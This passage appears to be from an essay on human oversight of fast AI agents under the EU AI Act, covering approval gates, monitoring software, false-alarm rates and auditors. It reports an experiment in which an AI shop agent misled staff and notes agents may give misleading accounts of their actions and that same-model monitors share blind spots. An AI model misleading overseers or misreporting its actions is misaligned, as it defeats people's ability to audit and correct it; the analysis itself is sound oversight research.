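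Speed and opacity both make oversight difficult. An agent that takes two actions a second takes 7,200 an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds to check an action can check 120 in that time, or one in 60, and no amount of training will change that much. Each action may also look reasonable when the plan behind it is not. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and misled company staff. The failure lay in the pattern of its actions rather than in any single one. A test with separate planted errors, like the one for the hospital, would not show whether an overseer could recognise such a pattern.

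The usual reply is that people need not check every action. The draft European standard has separate clauses for reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, monitoring continuously, and handling cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Reviewing afterwards would have been enough for the shop, because its losses were small and anyone who could read a weekly set of accounts would have noticed them. It would not be enough for an agent that deleted medical records or transferred money abroad, because the overseer would be competent to discover the damage but not to prevent it.

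For those actions, designers can make the agent wait for approval. Germany's driverless vehicles stop and request approval before an unusual manoeuvre, so the overseer needs good judgement rather than fast reactions. An agent could likewise need a person's approval for any payment over a certain amount. This works if designers can list the dangerous actions in advance and if approvals are rare enough for people to take seriously. Someone who approves 300 requests a day and has never seen a bad one is in the same position as a pilot with thousands of hours on autopilot. A system also will not request help with a mistake it fails to detect. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) calls it a flawed assumption that systems will hand control to humans in unusual situations.

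Other software can watch the agent and alert the overseer, which changes which skill matters most. If the software flags 80% of harmful actions and the overseer recognises 90% of those, together they catch 72%. A perfect overseer would raise that to only 80%, while software that flagged 95% would raise it to about 86% with the original overseer. False alarms also limit this approach. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of 7,200 harmless actions an hour, it would produce 144 false alerts, more than one person could check. An organisation in that position would gain more from better monitoring software than from a stricter qualification rule.

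AI monitors have their own weaknesses. In Bauer's economic model of AI liability, failures become harder to establish the more the checking system and the system it checks rely on the same underlying model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In a later version of its shop experiment, Anthropic added a second AI agent as "CEO". Results improved in the company's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is one informal trial, and newer models may do better, but it is a reason to keep a person who can check the accounts independently.

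Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect from those who audit or correct decisions later. Overseers of fast agents will mostly be auditors, and they will need to sample records, estimate error rates and investigate patterns. Years of clinical or legal practice would prepare them for only part of this work. They will also need records that the agent cannot edit, because an agent may give a misleading account of what it did.

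A more basic legal reply is that Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If even well-qualified people could not oversee a system, it would not comply, and the objection would be an argument against using that system rather than against competence standards. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent does not automatically count as high-risk. An office assistant that can read e-mail, run programs and spend money may fall outside every category in Annex III, in which case the Act does not require its user to assign a competent overseer.
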